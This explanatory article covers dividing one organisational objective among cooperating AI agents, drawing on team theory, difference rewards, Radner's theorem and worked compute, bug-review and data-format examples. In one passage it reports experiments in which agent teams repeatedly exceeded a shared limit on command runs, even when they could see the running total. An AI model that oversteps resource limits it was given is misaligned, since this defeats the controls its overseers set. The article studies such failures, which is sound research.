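# Dividing one organisational objective among many cooperating AI agents

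## What it means to divide one objective among many agents

When a job is too large for one worker, an organisation splits it among several. Increasingly, these workers are AI agents, which are language models that act over many steps, running commands, editing files and searching for information. The organisational objective, G, is the overall measure of what the organisation wants from the whole job. Each agent usually receives a local objective instead of G. The local objective is whatever the agent's instructions, training or rewards direct it to maximise, such as making a function faster, proving a lemma or finding out what a competitor charges. The problem is to determine when many agents, each pursuing a local objective, together produce what the organisation wanted.

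In a common arrangement, a lead agent splits the task into parts and assigns each part to a sub-agent. Anthropic's guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) illustrates this with code review. The lead agent has sub-agents check a proposed change for security holes, test coverage, style and fit with the program's architecture, then merges their reports into one review. G is something like "let good changes in and keep bad ones out", and no sub-agent has that as its objective.

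The same arrangement can be very large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one lead and 999 helpers that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The organisation wanted one theorem, while the helpers worked on fragments of it and had instructions to ask the lead if a fragment was unclear.

### Why divide the work at all

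Anthropic's documentation page *Subagents in the SDK* lists three uses for sub-agents: isolating context, running tasks in parallel and applying specialised instructions.

Context is the least familiar of these. A language model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. In a long session, every file the agent has read and every tangent it has followed stays in that window. This slows responses and raises costs, according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026). A sub-agent reads in its own window and returns a short summary.

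Parallel work saves time but usually costs more money. *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) compares a team of agents to a construction crew, which spends more in total than a lone builder but finishes jobs that the lone builder would finish slowly or never. On the larger of the paper's robot-routing tasks, six agents completed the search about twice as fast as one agent, in the median. Specialisation is probably a weaker reason to divide work among agents than among people in a firm, since sub-agents that run on the same model differ mainly in their instructions, their tools and what they have read.

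Arrow (1982) made a more general version of the point about context in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, where he observed that the case for decentralising decisions rests on the difficulty of moving information. If moving it were easy, an organisation could send everything to one place and compute the best allocation there. A limited context window is one form of that difficulty.

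Dividing an objective among agents does not always help. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds it mixed: teams tend to help where a task can be split into parallel pieces, and can do worse than a single agent where the steps are sequential or tightly coupled. In October 2026 Anthropic was advising developers that using fewer sub-agents can improve quality as well as lower cost. So division is easiest when the parts hardly affect one another. In an example from Ilin and Richtárik, one agent waters the garden while another goes shopping, and they don't need to coordinate. The modules of a program and robots that share a floor do need coordination, because a change to one part alters what is best for the others.

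### Two agents and twelve units of compute

Perhaps the simplest way for two parts to interact is through a shared resource. Suppose two agents share 12 units of computing power. The first agent produces work worth 20x − x² with x units, and the second produces work worth 16y − y² with y units. G is the sum of these two values.

Each extra unit of compute is worth less to an agent than the one before, and past some point extra units reduce the total value. The first agent does best with 10 units, which are worth 100 to it, while 9 or 11 units are worth 99. The second does best with 8, worth 64. If each agent took the amount best for it, they would use 18 units, but only 12 are available. A few ways of dividing the 12 compare as follows.

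| First agent's units | Second agent's units | Value from the first | Value from the second | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 100 | 28 | 128 |
| 8 | 4 | 96 | 48 | 144 |
| 7 | 5 | 91 | 55 | 146 |
| 6 | 6 | 84 | 60 | 144 |
| 4 | 8 | 64 | 64 | 128 |

The best split is 7 and 5. Going from 6 and 6 to 7 and 5 adds 7 to the first agent's value and takes 5 from the second's, a net gain of 2. Moving one more unit the same way adds 5 and takes 7, a net loss of 2. Fractions of a unit don't help, because if the agents use all 12 units, G is 146 − 2(x − 7)², which is highest at x = 7. Leaving units idle would lower G, since at 7 and 5 both agents would still gain from having more.

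If either agent takes whatever it can use and leaves the rest, the organisation gets 128, which is 18 less than it could have had, even though neither agent has malfunctioned.

Teams of agents have exhausted resources they share. In the work that Martin describes, the researchers first ran about 100 agents on one machine and had to stop or restart more than half of those runs because memory, disk or processing power ran out. They eventually solved this by giving each agent its own virtual machine, which removed the shared limit. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) studied a three-agent team with an explicit limit of 20 command runs for the whole team. The agents had a good reason for each run, but the team exceeded the limit in all five trials. When the agents could see the running total, the team still went over the limit in four of five trials. It stayed within the limit only when the software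 around the agents kept count and refused the twenty-first run. There were only five trials per arrangement, but the difference between five overruns and none is hard to attribute to luck.

### Three meanings of success

To say that local objectives "work" can mean at least three things, and the example separates them.

The weakest claim is that the intended outcome, the combination of actions with the highest G, also maximises the sum of the local objectives. The split of 7 and 5 satisfies this claim because G in the example is that sum.

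A second claim is that the intended outcome is stable, meaning that no agent can do better on its own local objective by changing only its own action. Whether the 7 and 5 split is stable depends on the rules. If the first agent can take a unit that the second is holding, it will, because eight units are worth 96 to it and seven are worth 91. If agents can only claim free units and release their own, the split is stable.

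The third claim, that the agents actually get there, can fail. Suppose again that agents can take only free units, and that the first agent starts early and claims 10. The second takes the remaining 2, and the allocation then stays fixed because the first has all it can use and the second finds nothing free. Replacing both local objectives with G would not change this. If the first agent released one unit, G would drop from 128 to 127, because the unit sits idle until the second agent picks it up. Raising G from 128 to 146 requires both agents to change their holdings.

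Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, draws the same distinction for decision rules, which fix what an agent does given what it has observed. A person-by-person optimum is a set of rules that no agent can improve by changing only its own. The team optimum is the best possible set given what each agent knows. The two sometimes coincide, and a theorem by the economist Roy Radner gives conditions for this, but in the example they differ because of the shared limit. If there were 18 units to share, the only allocation that neither agent could improve alone would be 10 and 8, which is also the best allocation.

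### Five conditions

Local pursuit yields what the organisation intended when five things hold:

1. The organisation has written G down completely.
2. Each agent's effects on the others reach its local objective.
3. The agents have, or can pass on, the information they need.
4. They report truthfully and pursue the objectives they receive.
5. They do not settle on a stable outcome that is worse than the best one.

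The first is easy to overlook because the arithmetic shows no error. Suppose the organisation also wanted one unit of compute held back for checking the work, but nobody included this in the formulas. Then 7 and 5 is the correct solution to the formulas, but not to the problem the organisation wanted to solve. Ethical limits that everyone took for granted can be left out in the same way.

The second condition concerns spillovers, the effects of an agent's action on G that its local objective leaves out. When the first agent goes from seven units to eight at the second's expense, its own value rises by 5 while G falls by 2. The spillover is the change in G minus the change in the agent's own value, here −7, which is exactly what the second agent loses. Ilin and Richtárik add this quantity to each agent's local objective as a correction. An agent with an exact correction ranks its options by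 their effect on G, though in practice they approximate the correction. In their routing experiment, three agents each steered three robots across a shared floor, and the correction consisted of information about collisions with other agents' robots. The team found collision-free plans in every run with corrections, but rarely without them. A price on the shared resource can also account for spillovers if someone sets it at the shadow price, the gain in G from one more unit.

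Missing information is a separate problem from spillovers. In one version of the trial, Heng's overspending teams could see the running total, but nothing seems to have made an agent count the team's loss from a run when deciding whether to use one. Another of Heng's experiments is a clearer case of missing information. Several teams commit, revert and re-apply changes to one shared setting, and a model must identify which change is now in force. It solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. With that event hidden, it solved between 12 and 17, about what guessing among three options would give. Longer reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes did not raise the score significantly above chance, but adding one sentence that stated the missing fact brought it back to 40. In the running example, the corresponding facts are the two value formulas, and a lead agent that does not know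 them cannot pick out 7 and 5.

The lead could ask the agents what the units are worth to them, and then the fourth condition matters. Suppose the second agent exaggerates and reports that y units are worth 20y − y². The two agents look identical to the lead, so it gives each of them 6 units. The second agent's true value rises from 55 to 60, and G falls from 146 to 144.

Ilin and Richtárik illustrate the fifth condition with two program modules whose shared interface can change only if both agents edit at once. Either edit alone breaks the program, so each agent is right to leave its module as it is. Their proof that a team converges on the best solution has to assume that no such traps exist. The assumption requires only that the agents' possible solo improvements add up to some fixed fraction of what remains to be gained, but in a trap they add up to zero.

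The five conditions assume that the agents are competent. Ilin and Richtárik make competence a separate assumption, and their agents captured on average about two thirds of the available improvement in three steps of search. Not every task needs all five conditions. If the parts do not interact, there are no spillovers to correct. If a lead agent already knew both formulas, it could order the split of 7 and 5 directly, and the sub-agents' views on compute would no longer matter.

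### Teams, prices and firms

Three older bodies of work bear on this, and all of them took shape within a few years of each other.

The economics of teams goes back to Jacob Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), which presented the team as a particularly simple form of organisation to study first. Marschak and Radner set out the full theory in a 1972 book. The theory takes as given the information structure, meaning who knows what when each decision is made, and looks for the decision rules that maximise the expected value of the common objective. It bears mainly on the third condition. Researchers have begun to apply it directly to AI. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) poses team problems of this kind to language models.

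Dual decomposition comes from optimisation, where George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published an early and influential decomposition method in 1960. The general idea is to solve each part of a large problem separately at a given price, then adjust the price until the shared limit holds, which addresses the second condition. Varaiya explains the appeal by comparison with a competitive economy, which coordinates thousands of parties while telling them little more than prices. In 1972 Varaiya also listed drawbacks. Most of the methods required the problem to have a fairly strict form, and almost all suited only one-off decisions.

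Transfer pricing, the business version, sets what one unit of an organisation pays for another unit's output. Economic analysis of it dates from papers by Paul Cook in 1955 and Jack Hirshleifer in 1956. Division managers, unlike the parts of an optimisation problem, have reasons to distort what they report, so work on transfer pricing has to address the second and fourth conditions together.

Team theory and principal-agent theory differ on whether members share the organisation's goals. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information. Members of such a team therefore do not pursue aims that conflict with the organisation's. In a principal-agent relation, by contrast, one party engages another whose goals differ from its own. Groves, who applied the methods of team theory to this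 case in 1973, noted that employees may pursue aims very different from the organisation's, particularly when its leaders cannot monitor them.

Thomas Marschak (2006), in *Organization Structure*, likened loyal team members to "well-programmed robots", and the comparison is nearly literal for AI sub-agents that follow their instructions. But a team by definition has a common objective, and a sub-agent typically has only its local one. The first agent in the example takes ten units whether it is selfish or obedient, because its instructions reward taking ten. This kind of conflict comes from how the work was divided, and a better division can remove it. It is harder to rule out conflict that comes from the agents themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that quirks that are harmless in a single agent might compound across many into outcomes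 nobody wanted, and that very little is known about how agents behave together in complex real settings.

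## Local objectives that agree with the shared one

In the compute example, the first agent's local objective rises when it goes from seven units to eight at the second's expense, while G falls. A factored objective rules this out. Whenever one agent changes its own action and the others hold theirs fixed, a factored objective rises exactly when G rises. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, state the condition with signs. Let g be an agent's local objective, and let z and z′ be two outcomes that differ only because this agent acted differently. Then g is factored if, for every such pair,

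sign[g(z) − g(z′)] = sign[G(z) − G(z′)].

The condition requires an agent's local objective and the shared objective G to change in the same direction, but not by the same amount. It also allows a change that improves G to lower other agents' local objectives by any amount.

### Three candidates

The simplest factored objective is G itself. If every agent's reward is G, the two sides of the condition are identical. Wolpert and Tumer call this a team game.

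Rewarding each agent for its own output usually fails the condition, even when the outputs add up to exactly G, as they do in the compute example. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) gives a starker example from road traffic. Six drivers travel between two towns, each trying to minimise their own cost, while the planner wants to minimise the total. With two routes, three drivers take each, and every trip costs 83. The planner then opens a low-cost link between the routes, which creates a third path. The traffic settles with two drivers on each path, and every trip now costs 92 because each driver ignores the delay they cause the others. No driver can lower their own cost by switching. The same problem occurs in data networks. In the paper's simulations, routers that each chose the lowest-cost path for their own packets had costs up to 32%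 higher per packet than routers that learned from difference rewards, even though the learning routers had less information about the network.

An agent's difference reward is G with its action, minus G with that action removed or replaced by a fixed default. The proof that it is factored takes two lines:

1. The subtracted term does not contain the agent's actual action, so it stays the same when the agent changes that action alone.
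2. Any such change therefore moves the difference reward and G by the same amount, and so in the same direction.

The proof works for any subtracted term that depends only on the other agents, which includes any default. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (2024) makes the equivalent point that subtracting the value of G without the agent does not change the agent's best response to the others.

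In the compute example, suppose the second agent asks for 8 units and gets whatever the first leaves. Without the first agent, the second would get all 8, worth 64, so the first agent's difference reward is G − 64. This is 82 if the first agent takes 7 units, 80 if it takes 6 or 8, and 64 if it takes 10, so it now takes 7 units instead of the 10 it took before.

With difference rewards, when one agent changes its action alone, its reward and the shared objective G change by the same amount. This is slightly stronger than the definition, which only requires them to change in the same direction. It makes the agents' interaction a potential game, which is a game with a single function that changes by exactly the agent's gain whenever one agent changes its action alone. Here that function is G. If agents change their actions one at a time, and only when they gain, G rises with every change. With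 finitely many outcomes, G cannot rise forever, so the agents must reach a point where no agent can gain by changing its action alone.

Some potential games have a common function other than G. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) covers local objectives in which an agent's payoff from a resource depends on how many agents have chosen it. These games always have a stable outcome, but it may not be the best one for G. The designer therefore has to pick a payoff rule under which even the worst stable outcome achieves a good fraction of the highest possible value of G.

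### Two reviewers and three bugs

Two agents review the same program. One finds bugs a and b, and the other finds b and c. The shared objective, G, is the number of distinct bugs found, which is 3.

| Local objective | One reviewer | The other | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own count | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| G | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Difference reward | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

If either reviewer had been absent, the team would still have found two bugs, so each has a difference reward of 1. Neither earns anything for b. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) gives the general rule that, when the values of separate items add, an agent's difference reward is the value of the items it alone secured. This reward agrees with the organisation's objective. If a reviewer found a new bug d instead of b, its own count would stay at 2, while G and its difference reward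 would both rise by 1.

The difference rewards here sum to less than G, but they can also sum to more. If a job is worth 10 and needs both of two agents, each agent's difference reward is 10. This hardly matters when the rewards are numbers in a training run, but it is awkward when they are money, because the organisation would owe 20 for work worth 10. Groves payments to managers have the same form.

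The Shapley value does add up to G. Each agent's share is the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the team could have assembled. Each reviewer adds two bugs if it comes first and one if it comes second, so its share is 1.5. But the Shapley value is not factored. If a reviewer found a minor bug worth 0.4 in place of b, G would rise from 3 to 3.4, but that reviewer's share would fall from 1.5 to 1.4. *Compensation Design* (2026) also reports that when agents bear private costs and the payer has a limited budget, Shapley shares can leave the team with no stable outcome unless agents randomise.

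### Why not simply reward everyone with G

G is just as factored as the difference reward and needs no extra computation. Its weakness shows when agents have to learn from it.

Suppose an agent tries an action that raises G by 1, while 100 other agents each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The variances add to 100, so the combined noise has a standard deviation of 10. The agent would have to try the action and an alternative about 800 times each for the difference in average G to reach two standard errors. If the agents' contributions to G add, the difference reward removes the other agents' noise, and one try of each option is enough.

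Wolpert and Tumer call this second requirement learnability. It is a ratio of signal to noise: how much a reward changes when the agent itself acts differently, divided by how much it changes when the others do. Own output scores very well if it depends on nobody else, and G scores badly in a large team. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, note that in general a team's rewards cannot be both factored and perfectly learnable for every agent. The sensible aim is therefore the most learnable of the factored rewards. They discuss two:

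- The wonderful life utility is the difference reward with a fixed default, G(z) − G(others' actions, default). The name refers to the Frank Capra film and the idea of a world in which the agent had never existed.
- The aristocrat utility subtracts an average instead. It is G(z) minus the mean of G over all the actions the agent might have taken, with the others' actions held fixed.

Under mild approximations, the aristocrat utility is the most learnable reward of this type, but it is harder to compute because it requires evaluating G for many alternative actions instead of one.

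Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari compared rewards on a packing problem in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*. The team had to fit 20 items into as few bins as possible, and each agent chose the bin for one item. After 200 steps, agents that learned from the wonderful life utility used 3.32 bins on average, compared with 7.84 for agents that learned from G. With the wonderful life utility, 72% of runs finished within one bin of the best result, while no run with G did. Simulated annealing, a standard method that tries random changes and mostly keeps the improvements, averaged 6.00 bins, so it also did better than the agents that learned from G, even though their reward was perfectly aligned. Both rewards are factored, so learnability is the natural explanation for the gap between them.

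The choice of default does not affect whether the reward is factored, but it can greatly affect learning. In another of Wolpert and colleagues' experiments, 100 agents each chose music formats, and a default of "chooses every format" beat a default of "chooses none" by more than two orders of magnitude. Team size also matters. When Tumer and Wolpert had agents select a subset of faulty devices whose errors would cancel out, the aristocrat utility's advantage over greedy search grew with the number of devices, reaching a factor of twenty at 1,000.

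The agents in these experiments were simple learners that tracked running averages of past rewards. A language model can often predict the effect of its action from the task description, without 800 tries. Learnability probably matters most for language-model teams when someone is training the models or tuning their prompts against a measured score.

### Factored is not enough

Suppose two agents must each choose data format A or B. G is 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently, because then nothing works.

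Suppose both agents have G as their objective and currently use B. Either agent that switches alone takes G from 6 to 0, so neither switches. Difference rewards do not help, because they only subtract a term that the agent cannot affect. Wolpert and Tumer prove that the stable outcomes of a factored system are local maxima of G, and both agents using B is a local maximum but not the best one. In team theory, it is a person-by-person optimum but not the team optimum. The fifth condition therefore fails even though there is nothing wrong with the agents' objectives.

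The outcome depends on what each agent expects the other to do. If an agent thinks the other will choose A with probability p, then A is worth 10p to it and B is worth 6(1 − p), so A is better when p is above 0.375. Two agents that know nothing about each other and treat the other's choice as a coin toss will both pick A. Agents get stuck on B when they have a reason to expect it, such as a code base that already uses it. A lead agent can move them to A with one instruction, provided that it reaches both and each expects the other to follow it.

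For some kinds of G, there is a limit to how bad a stable outcome can be. *Compensation Design* cites Vetta (2002) for guarantees of this type when G has diminishing returns, meaning that an agent adds less the more the others have already done. In bug hunting, for example, a stable outcome under difference rewards finds at least half as many bugs as the best plan. Some agent could find each bug that only the best plan finds by switching to its part in that plan. Since no agent gains by switching, the bugs that each agent alone is finding must be at least as many as the missed bugs it would find by switching. Adding this up over all agents, the team finds at least as many bugs as it misses from the best plan.

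The A-or-B choice has no such lower bound, because choosing A is worth more when the other agent has also chosen it. Both agents choosing B would still be stable if the 6 were replaced with 0.01.

### The cost of asking what would have happened

Calculating a difference reward requires the value of G in a situation that never occurred. If G is a formula, a team of n agents needs only n extra evaluations. Wolpert and Tumer's routers deleted the relevant traffic from the cost formula, so they did not have to simulate how the network would have reacted without it.

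A team of language models rarely has a formula for calculating how one agent's message affected the shared result. Each message changes what every later agent reads, so estimating what would have happened with a different message requires either rerunning the rest of the job or predicting how it would have gone. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that estimating such counterfactuals takes more computation as the record gets longer and the number of messages grows.

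*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a difference reward for a team of two agents. A Thinker writes out reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. The Thinker's reward is the team's score minus the score the Solver gets when it answers alone. A Thinker that added nothing gets zero, whereas a shared reward would have credited it for the Solver's work. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, this method beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models in the main comparison. Results elsewhere were mixed. On one contest set, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 52.5% for one model and fell from 57.5% to 45% for another. The method also made extra scoring calls, so it used more computation than the shared reward. It has no matching counterfactual for the Solver, because without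 the Solver there is no answer to score.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, assign credit to messages without removing any agent. They go back to the point where an agent wrote a message, have the same agent write alternatives, run the rest of the team to the end several times from each, and compare the average results. An alternative's credit is its average minus that of the other alternatives, a measure closely related to the aristocrat utility. With four reruns per alternative, their rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on sixteen fresh reruns. Two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room to do better. A model they trained to predict the same values reached 0.29.

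Better credit assignment also improved the team's accuracy. After training on the same number of runs, a two-agent team scored 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% when every message in a run shared one score. Reruns can also reduce the number of messages generated, because they reuse everything written before the message being evaluated. Two opening messages with four continuations each take 10 messages, while eight separate two-agent runs take 16. The accuracy advantage looked smaller when the models could write longer answers. Averaged over four benchmarks, the gain over the untrained model was 2.26 points, compared with 1.17 for training with a learned predictor.

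Reruns rank the opening agent's alternatives less consistently in longer chains. Chen and colleagues compared the rankings from two halves of the reruns and found a correlation of 0.64 for a two-agent chain, 0.15 for five agents and 0.01 for ten, mainly because the alternatives hardly differed in value. The opening agent in the ten-agent chain was a "Reader", and the wording of its message barely affected the final answer. The method also needs a complete record of everything that affects the later agents. If an agent has altered something in the outside world that nobody can restore, a rerun no longer gives a valid comparison of the alternatives.

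Learning a local objective and reusing it takes less computation. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, do this for systems that chain together language models, search tools and other components. For each component, they sample pairs of outputs, run the later components to see which output leads to the better final result, and train a reward model to prefer that one. The local reward is meant to rank outputs in the same order as their expected effect on G, a property close to being factored. The reward model goes out of date whenever another component changes, so they keep refitting it on small batches of new data. Across five systems, the average relative improvement over strong baselines was 11.92%. Their proof guarantees convergence only to a point that no single component can improve, so a system caught in the A-or-B trap would stay there.

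### When each agent does its part and the team fails

Most sub-agents today get their local objective from a prompt, and nobody checks whether it is factored. *MASPO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for cases where it isn't. The system rewrites the agents' prompts one at a time and has a judge model compare the results before and after. It records a misalignment case when an agent's own output improves but the next agents' outputs or the final answer do not. For example, a summary might become tidier but lose a figure that the next agent needed. This broad definition also includes improvements that made no difference later. The system shows the collected cases to the model that writes the next round of prompts.

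Over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, a team of agents working in sequence averaged 65.31% with its original prompts and 70.39% with prompts from the full method. The average was 67.77% when the judge looked only at each agent's own output. Improving each agent's own output therefore produced about half of the gain, and checking how that output affected the rest of the team produced the other half. Collecting the misalignment cases contributed about 0.7 points. Wang and colleagues found that the best scoring rule put more weight on an agent's own output and its immediate successors than on the final answer. This would be expected if the final answer is a better aligned but noisier signal.

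Agents with mismatched objectives can also keep each other from reaching their targets, even when both work competently. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, analyse two agents that take turns revising a shared answer, each moving it a small step towards its own fixed target. In the simplest version, the answer is one number and the targets are 0 and 10. If both agents pull equally hard, the answer settles at 5. If the agent with the target of 10 pulls three times as hard, the answer settles at 7.5. More turns do not bring either agent closer to its target, because the pulls already balance.

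With small steps, this resting point minimises the sum of the two agents' losses. The pair behaves as though it shared a single objective, but nobody chose that objective, and its weights depend on how strongly each agent's prompt and examples pull on the result. The compromise is correct if the organisation wanted exactly that blend, but if it wanted 0 and added the other agent as a helper, the helper has made the result worse.

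Cosentino and colleagues worked this out for small transformers solving regression problems, where each turn really is a step of this kind, so the exact figures will not apply to agents that write code or reports. They also show a remedy in the same model, which is to let the helper choose a new target every turn. The helper can then move the shared answer straight to the main agent's goal, faster than the main agent would alone. It can infer the right correction from the main agent's last move without knowing the goal, as long as it knows how strongly that agent pulls the answer in each direction.

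## Agents that know different things

Agents that share one objective can still fall short of what the organisation could achieve, because each knows only some of the facts. Team theory isolates this problem by giving every agent G itself as its objective, which removes spillovers and conflicting aims. This leaves mainly the third condition, the information that agents have or can pass on.

### The team model

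The model that Marschak and Radner developed has four parts, which Varaiya sets out compactly:

- The state of the world, s, covers everything relevant that the agents do not control. Each state has a probability p(s).
- Each agent i observes a signal yᵢ = ηᵢ(s), which depends on the state. The functions η₁, …, ηₙ make up the information structure.
- Each agent has a decision rule δᵢ, which fixes an action aᵢ = δᵢ(yᵢ) for every signal it might observe.
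- The team has one common payoff, u(s, a₁, …, aₙ), which here is G.

The value of a set of rules is its expected payoff:

V(δ₁, …, δₙ) = Σₛ p(s) · u(s, δ₁(η₁(s)), …, δₙ(ηₙ(s))).

The team settles its rules before anyone observes a signal. Each agent therefore knows how the others would respond to any signal, but not which signals they have observed. The agents must also agree on the probabilities. Varaiya calls this assumption crucial, because the model cannot describe agents with different expectations.

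A set of rules is a person-by-person optimum if no agent can raise V by changing only its own rule. It is a team optimum if no other set of rules has a higher V, so every team optimum is also a person-by-person optimum. A person-by-person optimum may not be a team optimum, even when no agent lacks information. For example, the two agents both keep data format B because neither can raise V by switching alone.

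### Radner's theorem

In 1962 Radner found conditions under which the converse does hold, so that a team that nobody can improve alone is the best possible team. Yüksel and Saldi (2017), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions*, give a modern version, with three main conditions:

1. The team is static, meaning that no agent's action affects what another agent observes.
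2. In every state, the payoff is a concave and differentiable function of the actions. Concave means that it curves downwards or is flat in every direction, and differentiable means that it has no kinks.
3. The expected payoff has an upper limit, and the averages used in the proof are finite.

Each agent must also be free to choose its action whatever the others choose.

We can see why the theorem holds by imagining all the agents shifting gradually from a person-by-person optimum to any rival set of rules.

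1. The signals stay the same during the shift, because the team is static. In each state the actions therefore move along a straight line, and the payoff along that line is concave. An average of concave functions is concave, so the expected payoff is too.
2. Because the payoff has no kinks, the initial slope of the expected payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each agent's own shift.
3. None of these terms is positive, since no agent can gain by changing its rule alone.
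4. A concave function that does not rise at the start never rises later, so the rival rules are no better.

The second step fails if the payoff has a kink. Suppose two agents make matching parts. Each matched pair adds 10 to G, and an agent that makes *a* parts reduces G by *a*². If each makes one part, G is 10 − 1 − 1 = 8. An agent that makes a second part alone lowers G to 5, and one that stops lowers it to −1, so neither changes, even though G would be 12 if both made two parts. This payoff is concave, but it has a kink wherever the two agents make the same number of parts. The theorem also fails in the compute example, for a different reason. Because the agents share a limit of 12 units, what one may take depends on what the other holds.

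*Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008) shows that Radner's theorem still holds when agents have different local objectives, if those objectives form a potential game whose common function is concave. Under difference rewards that function is G, so the theorem also covers static teams trained on them, provided G meets the other conditions.

### What sharing information is worth

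A quadratic payoff of the kind that Ui analyses makes it possible to put a number on shared information. Suppose two agents each decide how far to push a change to the same product, and

G = 2a₁θ₁ + 2a₂θ₂ − a₁² − a₂² − 2q·a₁a₂.

Here θ₁ and θ₂ measure how promising each agent's change is, and in which direction. They are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. How strongly the two actions interact is measured by q, which lies between −1 and 1, making G concave. Two actions in the same direction partly duplicate each other when q is positive and reinforce each other when it is negative.

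Suppose first that each agent sees only its own θ. Setting the slope of expected G to zero gives the first agent's best action:

a₁ = θ₁ − q × (the average of a₂, given θ₁).

The first agent learns nothing about θ₂ from θ₁, so it can only use the overall average of a₂. The same holds for the second agent, so each agent's average action equals −q times the other's, and both averages must be zero. Each agent therefore sets its action equal to its own θ. G is then θ₁² + θ₂² − 2qθ₁θ₂, which averages 2. By Radner's theorem, no other pair of rules does better with this information.

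If both agents see both signals, each can respond to the other's actual action. The solution is a₁ = (θ₁ − qθ₂)/(1 − q²), and a₂ is the same with the indices swapped. G becomes the previous expression divided by 1 − q², so its average is 2/(1 − q²).

| Interaction q | Private signals | Shared signals | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
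| 0.9 | 2 | 10.53 | 8.53 |

For example, let q be 0.5 and both θs be 1. With private signals, each agent pushes by 1 and G is 1. With shared signals, each agent sees that the other will push the same way, so it pushes by only two thirds, and G is 1.33.

A message in one direction yields exactly half the gain. If the first agent tells the second what θ₁ is and hears nothing back, expected G at q = 0.5 is 2.33. Part of this gain comes from the first agent acting more strongly, at θ₁/(1 − q²), because it knows the second will adjust to its action. If it acts as though nobody had read its message, expected G is only 2.25, so the full one-way gain requires the sender to know that the other agent will use the message.

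By these figures, the agents should not communicate at q = 0.5 if the resources used by each message reduce the team's payoff by more than 0.33. Delay can also reduce the payoff. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) notes that Marschak and Radner also studied how much information to collect when more of it takes longer to arrive. Agents can also send a summary, such as a price for a shared resource, instead of the signal itself.

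### Which tasks to keep together

The gain from sharing is 2q²/(1 − q²), so it depends on how strongly the two tasks interact, not on their relative importance or uncertainty. Weak interactions add little to the gain because q is squared. At q = 0.1, perfect communication raises G by only 1%.

Now suppose there are four tasks, A to D, and two agents that cannot exchange messages. A and B interact at q = 0.9, as do C and D, and no other pairs interact. If one agent takes A and B and the other takes C and D, each has the two signals it needs, and expected G is about 21. If one agent takes A and C and the other takes B and D, expected G is 4. The number of agents and the amount each one knows are the same in both cases. An organisation should therefore divide work where the parts interact least, even if that gives one agent very different kinds of work.

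The formula leaves out the burden of giving one agent more to do, which for an AI agent includes using more of its context window. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which applies team theory to an organisation of AI agents trained on one shared payoff, says that adding agents shortens each agent's work but requires more coordination. The paper compares this trade-off with Bolton and Dewatripont's 1994 model of firms, which includes a penalty for every communication link and often favours a hierarchy.

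Ui discusses a 1990 result by Crémer on whether to give agents the same information or different information. Suppose both agents care about a common θ with variance 1, and can observe it only with normally distributed noise of variance 1. They can read the same source or separate ones. When their actions partly duplicate each other (q = 0.5), separate sources give an expected G of 0.80 and a common source gives 0.67. When their actions reinforce each other (q = −0.5), a common source gives 2 and separate sources give 1.33. Agents with separate sources make different mistakes, which helps if their efforts overlap but hurts if their efforts need to match.

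### What to put in a report

Sub-agents usually send short reports instead of everything they have seen, so someone has to decide what the reports contain. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) studies language-model specialists that report to a coordinator. The coordinator can check the original records, but doing so uses extra resources.

In one of their problems, two providers must offer the same appointment slot. Suppose there are 100 slots, numbered 00 to 99. Each specialist knows which slot its provider offers and may report one digit of the number to the coordinator. If both report the first digit and the digits match, ten slots remain possible, and the coordinator may need ten more checks to find out whether the providers agree. If one specialist reports the first digit and the other reports the second, only one slot could suit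 both providers, and the coordinator needs only two checks to find out. The reports are equally long and accurate in both schemes, so grading each specialist's report separately would not show which scheme is better.

Ao and colleagues also split a planner's risk of error into the lowest risk achievable with the information in hand and the extra risk from using that information badly. More reasoning or a second reviewer can reduce only the extra risk. This would explain why, in Heng's experiment with the hidden event, stating the missing fact helped but longer reasoning did not.

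### When actions change what others see

Radner's theorem requires a static team, in which no agent's action affects what another observes. But much of what AI agents do is dynamic, as when one agent edits a file that another later reads.

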